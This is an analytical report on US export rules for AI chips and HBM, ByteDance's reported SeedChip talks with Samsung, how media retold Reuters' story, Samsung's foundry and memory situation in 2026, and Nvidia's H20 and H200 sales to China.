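If a 5-nanometer process fits 130 million transistors into a square millimeter, a die of 230 square millimeters counts as 29.9 billion transistors, just under the 30 billion limit. The chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs a die larger than 740 square millimeters to stay outside both performance bands, which counts as more than 96 billion. This estimate assumes the die is packed as tightly as possible, so BIS also lets the manufacturer estimate the number from the design file. Even then, the chip would have to be less than a third as dense as the process allows to get below 30 billion.

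A larger die lowers a chip's performance density but raises its transistor count, so a chip can meet the performance limits and still fail the transistor test. In that case, only a trusted designer's statement will help. A chip made on an older process could pass the transistor test. At about 40 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly the density of the 14-nanometer generation, a 740-square-millimeter die would have just under 30 billion transistors. However, it would use far more electricity for the same work.

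A low transistor count only removes the presumption that a chip is in the upper band. If Samsung knew that a chip with few transistors had a TPP of 5,000, it would still need a license.

These rules give ByteDance a legal reason, as well as technical ones, to work with an American or Taiwanese design partner. Qualcomm's later work for ByteDance reportedly stayed within the US limits. It is less clear who counts as the designer when a Chinese customer chooses the architecture and a partner turns it into a physical chip. The five definitions BIS added to the regulations with the rule do not include "designer".

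A small design company acting for ByteDance would also attract attention. The form that foundries must complete for authorized designers includes a question about whether any other party to the transaction is headquartered in China. If so, the foundry must investigate further before going ahead.

### Memory sold alone and memory in a package

The talks that Reuters reported also covered memory, for which BIS has separate limits. It introduced them in December 2024 with BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The measure for HBM is

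memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimeters

An exporter needs a license to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China if its bandwidth divided by its area is more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. An HBM4 stack delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, so it would have to cover at least 819 square millimeters to stay within that limit. That is about the size of the largest processors, and a real stack is a small fraction of that size. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips also applies to HBM, so the license requirement covers HBM made in Samsung's Korean factories.

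BIS makes an exception for HBM already packaged with a logic chip if the "dominant function" of the whole package is processing. BIS then judges the package as a processor, by its TPP and performance density. The exception does not cover HBM attached to a control chip that only passes data in and out, which BIS still treats as memory.

Restricting loose HBM more tightly than HBM in a finished package makes sense if the aim is to stop China from building its own accelerators. A Chinese company can attach loose HBM to any processor that a Chinese foundry makes for it, however fast, while HBM in a finished package comes with a processor that BIS has already limited. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took effect, according to The Korea Times. That was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators, at about eight stacks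 each.

The exception works only if the memory stays in the package. SemiAnalysis also reported that a distributor, CoAsia Electronics, had been sending Samsung's HBM to companies that packaged it for Chinese customers, who then removed the memory to use elsewhere. Samsung declined to confirm anything about its customers, and The Korea Times wrote that industry officials suspected the trade was taking place. If it happened on a large scale, BIS would have reason to look closely at any new package that combined a slow processor with a lot of Samsung's memory.

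Samsung's easiest option for SeedChip would have been to combine the processor and the HBM in Korea and ship the finished package. The HBM control applies to shipments into China and the other D:5 countries, so Samsung could also have sent the memory to a packaging plant in Taiwan. Selling the memory to ByteDance for a plant in China to attach to the processor would have required a license.

### Which chips Samsung could have made for ByteDance

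The table shows how these rules apply to several possible designs, assuming that Samsung uses an advanced process and attaches the HBM outside China, and that BIS issues no special notice.

| Chip for ByteDance's data centers | Does Samsung need a license? |
|---|---|
| TPP under 1,600, fewer than 30 billion transistors, designed by ByteDance | No |
| TPP of 2,368, die over 740 mm², 30 billion transistors or more, designed by ByteDance | Yes, because Samsung cannot overcome the presumption |
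| The same large chip, with an approved designer vouching for its performance | No |
| TPP of 2,368, die between 400 and 740 mm², with an approved designer | Yes, unless BIS accepts advance notice under NAC |
| TPP of 4,736, die of 800 mm² or less, any designer | Yes, and BIS would presumably refuse |
| TPP of 4,800 or more, any designer | Yes, and BIS would presumably refuse |

The small chip that ByteDance could have designed by itself would have been of some use. With a TPP just under 1,600, it could perform almost 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second. In the example with 20 billion active parameters, that is enough arithmetic for nearly 5,000 tokens a second, about twice what an H200's memory allows when it serves 32 people with short conversations. The main drawbacks would have been slow prefill, at about a tenth of the H200's speed, and a small die with less room along its edges to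 connect HBM. ByteDance would also have needed many more of these chips than H200s, along with the servers and networking to connect them.

Which row SeedChip belongs in depends on its peak speed at each precision, the total area of its logic dies, its transistor count, its manufacturing process, where it would be packaged, and whether a company other than ByteDance could vouch for the design. The South China Morning Post reported in December 2025 that ByteDance had a processor matching the H20, but this is only a partial clue, even if that processor was SeedChip. If it matched the H20's arithmetic speed, its TPP was about 2,368, and ByteDance probably needed an approved or authorized designer to have it made on an advanced process without a license. If it matched only the memory bandwidth, its TPP could have been below 1,600, and Samsung might have been able to make it based on its own count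 of the transistors.

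## What Reuters reported in February 2026

Reuters made the project known on February 11 in *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026). The article gave a purpose for the chip, a possible manufacturer, a date for the first samples and two production figures. It did not give the chip's speed, price or manufacturing process, or name a design partner, and Reuters published none of the specifications that would settle SeedChip's export status.

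Reuters based its report on four unnamed sources. Most of the claims came from only one or two of them.

| Claim | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| ByteDance is developing an AI chip and is in talks for Samsung to make it | Two people |
| ByteDance aims to receive samples by the end of March | The same two people |
| It plans to produce at least 100,000 of the chips, which are for inference, in 2026 | One of those two and a third person |
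| It wants to increase production gradually to as many as 350,000 (no date) | One source |
| The talks with Samsung include access to scarce memory chips | One source |
| It plans to spend over 160 billion yuan ($22 billion) on AI procurement in 2026, more than half of it on Nvidia chips and its own chip | One source |
| The project's code name is SeedChip | Reuters names no source |
| An executive, Zhao Qi, promised staff continued support for AI development | A fourth person, briefed on the meeting |

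It is unclear whether the 350,000 figure, the budget and the detail about memory all came from one person. If they did, much of the story depends on how much that person knew about both engineering and purchasing. Even two sources may not be independent, since colleagues may have seen the same internal plan.

The fourth person said that Zhao, who oversees Doubao and its overseas version, Dola, told employees in January that ByteDance's models lagged behind those of leaders such as OpenAI and that AI spending would benefit every division. These remarks explain why ByteDance was buying so much computing power, but they add little about the chip and do not confirm any talks with Samsung.

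### The denial

A ByteDance spokesperson said in a statement that the information about the company's in-house chip project was inaccurate, without elaborating. Samsung declined to comment.

ByteDance's statement would be true if Reuters had got a single detail wrong, such as the chip's code name, the target number of chips or the date samples were due. In the reply that Reuters published, ByteDance did not deny talking to Samsung or developing an inference chip. The phrase "in-house chip project" does not amount to an admission either, because Reuters paraphrased the statement instead of quoting it.

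ByteDance's 2024 denial had acknowledged early-stage chip projects, but this one offered no such detail. The company had reasons to say little even if the report was correct. Publicity could have drawn US officials' attention to a chip that might need an export license, and ByteDance still wanted to buy from Nvidia. But a company would deny a false report too, so the denial is weak evidence either way. Samsung's silence is even weaker evidence, because manufacturers rarely discuss their customers.

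In a June 2026 article about ByteDance's talks with Qualcomm, Reuters repeated that ByteDance was developing an AI chip for inference. The South China Morning Post's December report on an AI processor is separate evidence of such work. The talks with Samsung are less certain, because the many outlets that wrote about them in February were mostly repeating Reuters.

### How later accounts changed the story

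Some outlets repeated the report accurately. TechNode, for example, wrote that output could reach 350,000 "over time" and that the talks covered memory chips. Others made the plans sound larger or more definite.

The 350,000 figure changed most in other outlets' reports. Techstrong.it and Bork's *Bytedance Allegedly Plans to Produce Self-Developed AI Chips at Samsung* gave it as an annual rate. An article on an investment site, *ByteDance Secures Samsung Pact for 100k–350k AI Chips Challenging Alibaba*, said ByteDance planned to reach it in 2026. Reuters' source said only that ByteDance was looking to raise production progressively to that level, which could mean a yearly rate or a total. If it were a total for 2026, production in the chip's first year would have had to be three and a half times the minimum target.

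The talks also seemed to advance from one account to the next. Reuters wrote that ByteDance and Samsung were negotiating. Techstrong.it called the talks "advanced", the investment site announced a pact in its headline, and Bork wrote that ByteDance was said to have ordered at least 100,000 chips. Bork also wrote that production would start as early as March, when Reuters' sources expected samples.

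Techstrong.it and the investment site both specified HBM, while Reuters wrote of "memory chip supplies". HBM is a reasonable guess for an AI accelerator, but ByteDance also needs ordinary memory for its servers, and that was becoming more expensive too. The US limit on HBM sold separately to China does not cover ordinary server memory, so if ByteDance wanted both kinds, Samsung could have shipped the server memory to China much more easily.

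Other details probably came from the 2024 plan with Broadcom and TSMC. The investment site described SeedChip as a 5-nanometer ASIC, which is how Reuters had described the Broadcom chip two years earlier. SamMobile's *Would you like some (semiconductor) wafers with that?* (2026) also treated the chip that Samsung might make as the one ByteDance was developing with Broadcom. That may be right, since ByteDance could have taken an existing design to a new foundry, but Mo and colleagues mentioned the Broadcom project only as background and did not say that it had become SeedChip.

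Other reports also changed details of the budget and the denial. The Asia Business Daily's *China's ByteDance Developing In‑House AI Chip, In Talks with Samsung Electronics* attributed the spending plan to "the sources", although Reuters had cited only one. Bork wrote that about half the money would go to developing ByteDance's own chips, leaving out Nvidia. That would be $11 billion of the $22 billion, or $110,000 for each of 100,000 chips, which is implausibly high. The Decoder's *ByteDance turns to Samsung for custom AI chip production* said ByteDance "denies the chip project", although the company had disputed only the information about it.

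### The cost of 100,000 chips

Two months before the Reuters report, in December 2025, the Financial Times had reported a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Shah (2025), in *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026*. This was a small increase on the roughly 150 billion yuan that ByteDance spent in 2025, and more than half was for advanced chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* puts the amount for AI processors at 85 billion yuan, or 53 percent. Reuters's source gave almost the same total and share, and may have confirmed the earlier figures or simply read them. The new information in February was that the money for chips would cover ByteDance's own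 processor as well as Nvidia's.

Reuters did not report what SeedChip would cost. As a rough assumption, each finished chip, including its memory and packaging, would cost ByteDance between $5,000 and $10,000. ByteDance paid roughly $10,000 each for Nvidia's H20s in 2024, and The Standard gives a price of about $20,000 for an H200. Those prices include Nvidia's profit, so a custom chip ought to cost less than an Nvidia chip with similar memory.

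| Number of chips | Cost at $5,000 each | Cost at $10,000 each | Share of the $22 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | 2 to 5 percent |
| 350,000 | $1.75 billion | $3.5 billion | 8 to 16 percent |

These figures exclude servers, networking and the cost of designing the chip. The design cost is fixed, so each chip's share of it shrinks as production grows. If ByteDance spent $300 million on development, for instance, that would add $3,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 100,000 but less than $900 in a run of 350,000. ByteDance therefore has a reason to increase production even if the first 100,000 chips save it little money.

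The first 100,000 chips would cost 4 to 8 percent of the 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) for processors. That would leave more than 90 percent for other chips, so ByteDance was evidently not planning to replace Nvidia in 2026.

The chips could still have handled a useful amount of work. In the earlier example, an H200 serving 32 people with short conversations produced about 2,440 tokens a second. If SeedChip could do the same, 100,000 of them running at full load all day would produce

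100,000 × 2,440 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 21 trillion tokens a day

Doubao was processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025, so this would have been up to two-fifths of its traffic. By June 2026, when Doubao was processing 180 trillion, the share would have been about an eighth. The comparison is crude because demand falls at night, larger models produce fewer tokens per chip, and ByteDance's totals may include tokens in users' prompts, which take less time to process than tokens in answers. But it shows how quickly Doubao's growth could overtake a production target set at the start of the year.

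By May, ByteDance had raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion), according to two people cited by Feng (2026) in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. One of them attributed the increase partly to the rising cost of memory chips, so not all of the extra money would buy more computing power. ByteDance had also given domestic AI chips a larger share of the budget. Feng does not say whether a chip designed in China but made in South Korea would count as domestic.

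Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing a much larger budget of up to $70 billion. It would fund much of this from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* gives Bloomberg's range as 400 to 500 billion yuan and adds that spending could reach $100 billion in 2027. ByteDance was apparently still considering the $70 billion in September, when it obtained commitments for a $29.6 billion loan, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026). At $5,000 to $10,000 each, 100,000 SeedChips would use about 2 to 3 percent of the May budget and roughly 1 percent of $70 billion.

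### Whether the schedule was realistic

The March date for samples is hard to reconcile with negotiations still going on in February. Samples usually arrive half a year after tape-out, so ByteDance would have had to send a finished design to a foundry by about the end of September 2025.

Mo and colleagues do not say who was making the samples. Samsung may have already agreed to make them, and the two companies may now have been negotiating over volume production and memory. This would fit the report well, and a cautious customer might proceed this way. Or the samples may have been coming from a different foundry. In that case ByteDance would have had to adapt the design before Samsung could manufacture it, because each foundry's process has its own rules for laying out transistors and wiring. That would probably have ruled out large-scale production at Samsung in 2026.

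Other reports suggest that the chip was not ready that early. In December, the South China Morning Post reported progress on a tape-out, which implies that ByteDance had just sent off the design or was about to. Half a year from then would be June. LatePost dates the tape-out of ByteDance's TPU-style accelerator to 2026, which would make samples in March even less likely. If both outlets were describing SeedChip, the target was probably at least three months too early. A foundry can put a small batch ahead of other customers' wafers, but it still has to carry out every manufacturing step.

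Even if the samples arrived on time, Samsung would have had to start the last production wafers by the end of June to finish 100,000 chips in 2026, assuming those wafers took as long as the first ones. ByteDance would then have had three months to test the samples, get its models running on them and approve the design. Three months was not enough for OpenAI to qualify Jalapeño, although that project moved unusually fast. If ByteDance had needed two months to find and correct a fault, and Samsung another half-year to make the new version, the revised samples would have arrived at the end of November, too late for volume production that year.

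ByteDance could have saved time by ordering production wafers before it finished testing. If the chip then failed, it would have lost up to $1 billion on the assumptions above, or less if it stopped before buying the memory. A company with a $22 billion budget and a shortage of processors might accept that risk. ByteDance may also have had a head start, since 鲍 wrote that early versions of its AI chips were already in use. Engineers improving a working chip have less to test and already have some of the software.

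Memory and packaging were more likely to cause delays than the number of wafers, which would not have been a serious obstacle. A chip with the H20's speed needs a die of roughly 740 square millimeters to stay outside the US performance bands, and a standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 70 dies of that size. If half of them worked, 100,000 chips would require about 2,900 wafers. A large advanced plant can start tens of thousands in a month.

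Samples by the end of March were plausible only if the design had reached a foundry by the autumn of 2025. Producing 100,000 chips by December was possible, but the first version would have had to work almost perfectly, and ByteDance would have had to order most of the chips before knowing whether it did. Producing 350,000 in 2026 was not realistic. According to Chen, ByteDance was still working to secure manufacturing capacity in June, at least for its next CPU, and had turned to Qualcomm for help with that chip.

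## Samsung as chip manufacturer and memory supplier

ByteDance needed a foundry and a supply of memory, and Samsung could provide both. SK Hynix and Micron, the other large makers of HBM, do not run advanced foundries, and TSMC does not sell memory. Samsung's foundry was losing money, so a deal made sense for both companies in February 2026. By the end of the year, Samsung's advanced production lines were full, and it had much less need for a customer of ByteDance's size.

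### The foundry's losses

Samsung does not publish separate profit figures for its foundry, so outsiders can only estimate them. *Why TSMC’s capacity crunch opens the door for Samsung’s foundry* (Moon, 2026) cites industry estimates that the business has lost money since 2022. Beijing Bulletin's *Samsung Foundry rebound gathers pace on AI chip wins*, relaying a Korea Herald report, counts only five straight quarters of losses, ending with the first quarter of 2026. By either count, the foundry was losing money when Reuters reported the talks.

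Samsung's losses on non-memory chips had shrunk by the end of 2025, though. Daol Investment & Securities, a Korean brokerage, estimated that the foundry and System LSI, the division that designs Samsung's own processors, together lost 4.96 trillion won in the first half of 2025, 448 billion in the third quarter and 165 billion (about $114 million) in the fourth (Kim, 2026, *Samsung’s Non-memory Chip Business Signals Return to Profitability This Year*).

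The losses came largely from advanced capacity that Samsung had built without enough orders to fill it. A half-empty plant costs nearly as much in depreciation, labor and maintenance as a full one. A foundry in that position gains from almost any order that pays more than the cost of its materials, because the rest goes toward costs it would have had anyway.

Samsung had begun to win large customers before its talks with ByteDance. In 2025 it signed an eight-year contract with Tesla worth about $16.5 billion, and in the third quarter of that year it had record orders, mainly for advanced processes, according to Samsung (2025). But a new contract can take years to reach full production, and ByteDance wanted its chips in 2026.

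It is not clear how much suitable capacity Samsung had to spare. The company told investors that its advanced lines reached maximum utilization in the first quarter of 2026. But *Samsung Foundry's 4nm production fully booked through next year* (Shaik, 2026) reports that the foundry as a whole was running at only about 70 to 80 percent in the summer. Most of the idle machines were probably on older processes, which are less suitable for an AI chip.

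### The memory shortage

A source told Reuters that memory was in "exceptionally short supply" and that access to it made the deal particularly attractive, according to Mo and colleagues. Samsung's accounts show how severe the shortage became. Samsung (2026) reported record company-wide revenue of 93.8 trillion won and a record operating profit of 20.1 trillion won in the last quarter of 2025. Three quarters later, revenue was 195.3 trillion won and profit was 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion), according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

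Chips brought in about 99 percent of that profit. The chip division's operating margin was 72 percent, according to *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026). No manufacturer can double its memory output in nine months, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices.

Large buyers responded by signing contracts years ahead. By late October 2026, Samsung had sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027, and customers were asking for more. It had long-term memory contracts with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten others (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Samsung wants such contracts to cover 60 to 70 percent of its capacity in 2030. By late November, customers had reportedly booked most of its memory capacity through 2029 (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked*).

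Samsung expects the shortage to last into 2028. Building and equipping a new plant takes a long time. The next two generations of HBM (HBM4E and HBM5) also use larger chips with more layers of wiring, so a factory will get fewer of them from each wafer.

ByteDance needed little memory compared with what Samsung planned to make. Samsung's planned output of HBM4 for 2026 was more than 5.5 billion gigabits, or about 690 million gigabytes, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce. If each SeedChip had 141 gigabytes of HBM, as the H200 does, the first 100,000 would have needed 14 million gigabytes, equivalent to about 2 percent of that output. Production of 350,000 chips later would have needed 49 million gigabytes, or perhaps 7 percent. SeedChip might have used an older type of HBM, which would change the comparison somewhat. But Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI were reportedly the three largest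 buyers of Samsung's HBM4, and ByteDance would have been competing with Samsung's other customers for what they left.

### Memory in exchange for foundry orders

When memory is plentiful, a chip company can buy it from the cheapest supplier and have its processor made wherever it likes. In a shortage, the supplier can choose among buyers, so it can raise its price or ask for something else. Samsung's foundry needed orders, so Samsung could ask memory buyers to have their processors made there.

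An example shows why both sides might accept such a bargain. Suppose that Samsung charged $15,000 for each processed wafer and $15 for each gigabyte of HBM, and that 100,000 chips took about 2,600 wafers, a figure worked out below. ByteDance would pay

- 2,600 × $15,000 = $39 million for the wafers
- 100,000 × 141 × $15 = about $212 million for the memory

These prices are assumptions, but at any plausible prices the memory would be worth several times as much as the wafers. Even if Samsung's wafers cost ByteDance 50 percent more than another foundry's, the extra $13 million would be a small price for memory the processors could not work without. Samsung could have sold the same memory to someone else, so what it gained by tying the memory to the wafers was $39 million in wafer sales, some packaging work and a new foundry customer.

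Buying manufacturing, HBM and packaging together from Samsung could also shorten a customer's chip development by about 20 percent, according to an assessment cited by the Korean outlet Digital Today. But trouble at Samsung could then delay both the processor and the memory, and the customer may have to redesign a chip it had planned to make elsewhere. That would deter a company with secure manufacturing capacity at TSMC more than it would deter ByteDance, which reportedly was not using TSMC in 2025.

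AMD's dealings with Samsung suggest that this kind of bargain happens in practice. In March 2026 Samsung agreed to supply HBM4 for AMD's MI455X accelerator and ordinary memory for its server processors. The Korean newspaper Chosun Biz reported that Samsung might use the HBM as leverage to win some of AMD's advanced chip production, according to TrendForce's *AMD Secures Samsung HBM4 for MI455X* (2026). The two companies disclosed no such condition, but their announcement, published by AMD, mentions memory, foundry work and packaging together. The Daily Upside's *Pitted Against Dominant TSMC, Samsung Flexes Memory Muscle to Win Foundry Business* also describes memory as Samsung's bargaining chip.

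Farooqui (2026), writing a week after the Reuters report, relays speculation in South Korea that ByteDance was interested in Samsung's foundry only because it wanted Samsung's memory. This is hard to check. Reuters' source said the talks covered memory but did not say that Samsung had made a foundry order a condition of supplying it. ByteDance also had other reasons to want a foundry outside China. Still, the speculation fits what Samsung was reportedly doing with AMD a month later.

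### Samsung's other Chinese customers

Samsung had made an AI chip for a large Chinese internet company before. In December 2019, Samsung and Baidu announced that Samsung would mass-produce Kunlun, Baidu's first AI chip for data centers, from early 2020. Samsung used its 14-nanometer process and put the processor in one package with HBM. The chip could perform up to 260 trillion operations a second and read 512 gigabytes a second from memory. ByteDance was reportedly seeking much the same service, but the Baidu deal predated the US limits on advanced chips for China.

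More recently, Samsung's work for Chinese customers has been in car chips. The electric-car maker Nio uses Samsung's 5-nanometer process for its autonomous driving chip. In June 2026 Samsung was in talks with several larger Chinese carmakers, including BYD, about making driving chips on its 4-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes, according to a Seoul Economic Daily report summarized in TrendForce's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks With Chinese Carmakers Like BYD* (2026).

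These companies have few alternatives at home. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has a process comparable to other companies' 7-nanometer generation, but Huawei and other strategic customers take up most of that capacity. Much of the capacity left for others uses 14-nanometer or older processes. Chinese internet companies that design AI chips face the same shortage, which helps explain why Samsung appeals to ByteDance as well as to Nio and BYD. Car chips are easier to export, however, because some of the US performance limits apply only to data center chips.

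### The size of ByteDance's order

The number of wafers that ByteDance needed depends mostly on the size of the chip. A standard estimate of how many dies fit on a round wafer is

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and an assumed die of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest that can be printed, the terms are about 88 and 24, which leaves 64 dies.

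The yield is the share of those dies that work. At a yield of 60 percent, each wafer provides about 38 working processors, so 100,000 chips require about 2,600 wafers, close to the earlier rough estimate of 2,900.

| Yield | Good chips per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 chips | Wafers for 350,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26 | 3,900 | 13,700 |
| 60% | 38 | 2,600 | 9,100 |
| 80% | 51 | 2,000 | 6,800 |

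Yields depend on the size of the die as well as on the process, so a yield for one chip can be misleading about another. Samsung had reportedly raised the yield of its 2-nanometer process above 60 percent by the first quarter of 2026. If that figure was for phone processors of about 100 square millimeters, an 800-square-millimeter die would cover the area of eight of them, and all eight areas would have to be free of faults. The chance of that is

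0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percent

At that yield, Samsung would get about one good chip from each wafer, though the actual number would be higher because AI chips have spare processing units and faults tend to cluster. ByteDance would still probably have wanted an older process with fewer defects. The natural choices would have been Samsung's 5-nanometer process or its 4-nanometer process, which had reached stable yields.

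A production line that starts 20,000 wafers a month would use about 4 percent of its annual capacity to make 350,000 chips, and about 1 percent to make 100,000. Samsung could probably have found room for ByteDance even on a busy line.

At $15,000 a wafer, even the larger order would have brought the foundry only about $137 million. By Daol's estimate, Samsung's non-memory businesses lost the equivalent of more than $3 billion in the first half of 2025. Samsung presumably pursued ByteDance mainly because a company that planned to spend $22 billion on AI in a year could become a much larger customer.

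### How Samsung's advanced lines filled up

Some of Samsung's new work came from Nvidia, whose chips ByteDance hoped to replace. By June, Samsung was producing the Groq LP30, an AI accelerator, for Nvidia and was involved in making Nvidia's Thor processor for self-driving cars. It used its 4-nanometer and 8-nanometer processes for Nvidia's driving chips and Groq accelerators.

Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has a base die at the bottom, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor. Samsung makes the base die for HBM4 at its own foundry on the 4-nanometer process, so every additional stack takes up foundry capacity as well as memory capacity. Samsung's memory business was supplying more of these stacks, and its HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The demand that made memory scarce therefore also made it harder for ByteDance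 to get a processor made at Samsung.

By early August customers had booked all of Samsung's 4-nanometer capacity through 2027, and Samsung was offering its 5-nanometer process as a substitute, according to Shaik. Reuters reported that month that Samsung had raised prices by up to 15 percent on some new orders for 4-, 5- and 8-nanometer chips. Kim Rok-ho, an analyst at Hana Securities, told Moon that the size of the increase mattered less than Samsung's ability to ask for it and still get the order.

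TSMC was also short of capacity. Its 3-nanometer and 5/4-nanometer lines were fully booked in the second quarter, and companies that could not get enough chips from TSMC had to look elsewhere. In early July, Meta and Anthropic were reportedly considering Samsung for custom processors, and industry sources thought Samsung's order backlog could approach 50 trillion won (about $33 billion), according to Wang (2026), *Samsung Foundry comeback builds as Meta, Anthropic weigh chip deals*.

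Later that month Samsung announced a contract worth more than $200 billion to make chips for Broadcom through 2030, mainly on 2-nanometer and newer processes. The companies also agreed to work together on packaging and on memory for Broadcom's next AI accelerators, according to *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom* (Kim, 2026). *Samsung’s unmatched strength in memory, foundry and packaging keeps winning new orders* (Financial News, 2026) attributes Samsung's success that summer partly to its ability to offer chip manufacturing, memory and packaging.

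The $200 billion contract averages $40 billion a year over five years. Samsung's entire chip business outside memory had revenue of about 6.4 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of roughly $19 billion. The foundry would have to grow enormously to earn the full $200 billion from manufacturing, so the total may well include memory. Even a tenth of the contract would be far larger than ByteDance's reported plans for SeedChip.

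In October Samsung said it expected demand to exceed capacity in 2027 on all its processes of 8 nanometers and below, with utilization above 100 percent of the lines' rated output. It planned to add capacity at 8, 4 and 2 nanometers and to start production at a new plant in Taylor, Texas, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*. Chen (2026), in *Samsung's own memory unit pushes its foundry toward a 2027 capacity crunch*, contrasts the expected shortage with the years when the foundry struggled to fill its factories.

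In December, Amazon and Google were also reportedly considering Samsung because TSMC was short of 2-nanometer capacity (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). As the title suggests, any orders depend on whether Samsung can produce enough working chips from each wafer.

Samsung's production lines were full, but by most estimates its foundry was not yet profitable. Analysts had hoped for a profit as early as the third quarter, but Kwon reports that brokerages believed the foundry and System LSI were both still losing money in that quarter. Samsung also remained far behind TSMC, with 5.9 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter against TSMC's 72.5 percent. It still needed better prices and yields, and large customers that would return with their next chips. But it no longer needed small orders to keep its advanced machines busy, and US export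 rules further complicated ByteDance's order.

### Whether ByteDance placed an order

Neither Samsung nor ByteDance had announced a foundry order by early December 2026, and no confirmed order appears in Korean or English coverage of Samsung's foundry. Industry observers still regarded ByteDance as a potential customer four months after Reuters reported the talks, according to the June report on Chinese carmakers. The report also listed Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as potential customers, and described Baidu as one of the most likely.

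Other accounts of the foundry's recovery don't mention ByteDance. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, lists Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and BYD among the companies that had placed orders or were negotiating in June. The Korea Herald's survey of customers that month mentioned Nio, whose orders are probably small, but not ByteDance.

This does not rule out an order. A few thousand wafers would not stand out in Samsung's results, and both companies had reasons to keep quiet about a Chinese AI chip. ByteDance could also have ordered through a design partner. In October, for example, Samsung won a 2-nanometer order for cloud AI from Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others (Chen, 2026, *Samsung secures Faraday 2nm ASIC order, broadening AI and HPC footprint*). With such orders, the public may learn the design company's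 name but never its customer's. Samsung may also have made test samples for ByteDance without any agreement on volume production.

The talks probably did not lead to large-scale production in 2026. If ByteDance had wanted to start again in December, it would have faced higher prices at 5 nanometers, no unsold HBM for the following year, and 4-nanometer lines that were full until 2028 unless Samsung added capacity.

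## Nvidia's H200 sales to China, December 2025 to December 2026

Even if Samsung had immediately agreed to make SeedChip, ByteDance would have needed Nvidia's chips throughout 2026. The United States had to license their export to China, and China had to let them in. By May, Nvidia had some American licenses but still did not know whether China would accept any H200s.

### The H20 in 2025

ByteDance reportedly ordered more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips in 2024. Its supply became uncertain in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to ship the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supplies it no longer had enough buyers for. According to Nvidia's quarterly report of May 2026, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. A similar notice to Samsung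 could block an inference chip with fast memory, even if the chip were within the published performance limits.

US officials began reviewing license applications in late July, and a few Chinese customers soon had licenses. The officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue, but never put this into a regulation. Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under the licenses by late August, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter included no H20 sales to China.

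By the autumn the problem was a lack of orders. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in November that "sizable purchase orders never materialized," according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). She blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. That is about 5,000 chips at roughly $10,000 each.

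Chinese antitrust regulators also put pressure on Nvidia in September 2025, when they published a preliminary finding that it had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the degraded chips that US export rules required. A US license was therefore no longer enough to secure a sale, even before the H200 became available.

### The US decision to allow the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200 and similar chips. The US government would take a 25 percent fee, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. The decision offered Chinese companies a chip with more than six times the H20's computing power, as measured by total processing performance (TPP), the metric BIS uses.

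The BIS rule that carried out the decision took effect on January 15, 2026, and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The H200 is well below the rule's limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names as an example, comes within 1 percent of the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose that limit to fit AMD's chip.

To qualify for case-by-case review, according to BIS, Nvidia has to meet several conditions:

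- Its total shipments of the H200 to China and Macau may be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and Nvidia must give BIS a list of remote users based in or owned from China and several other countries.

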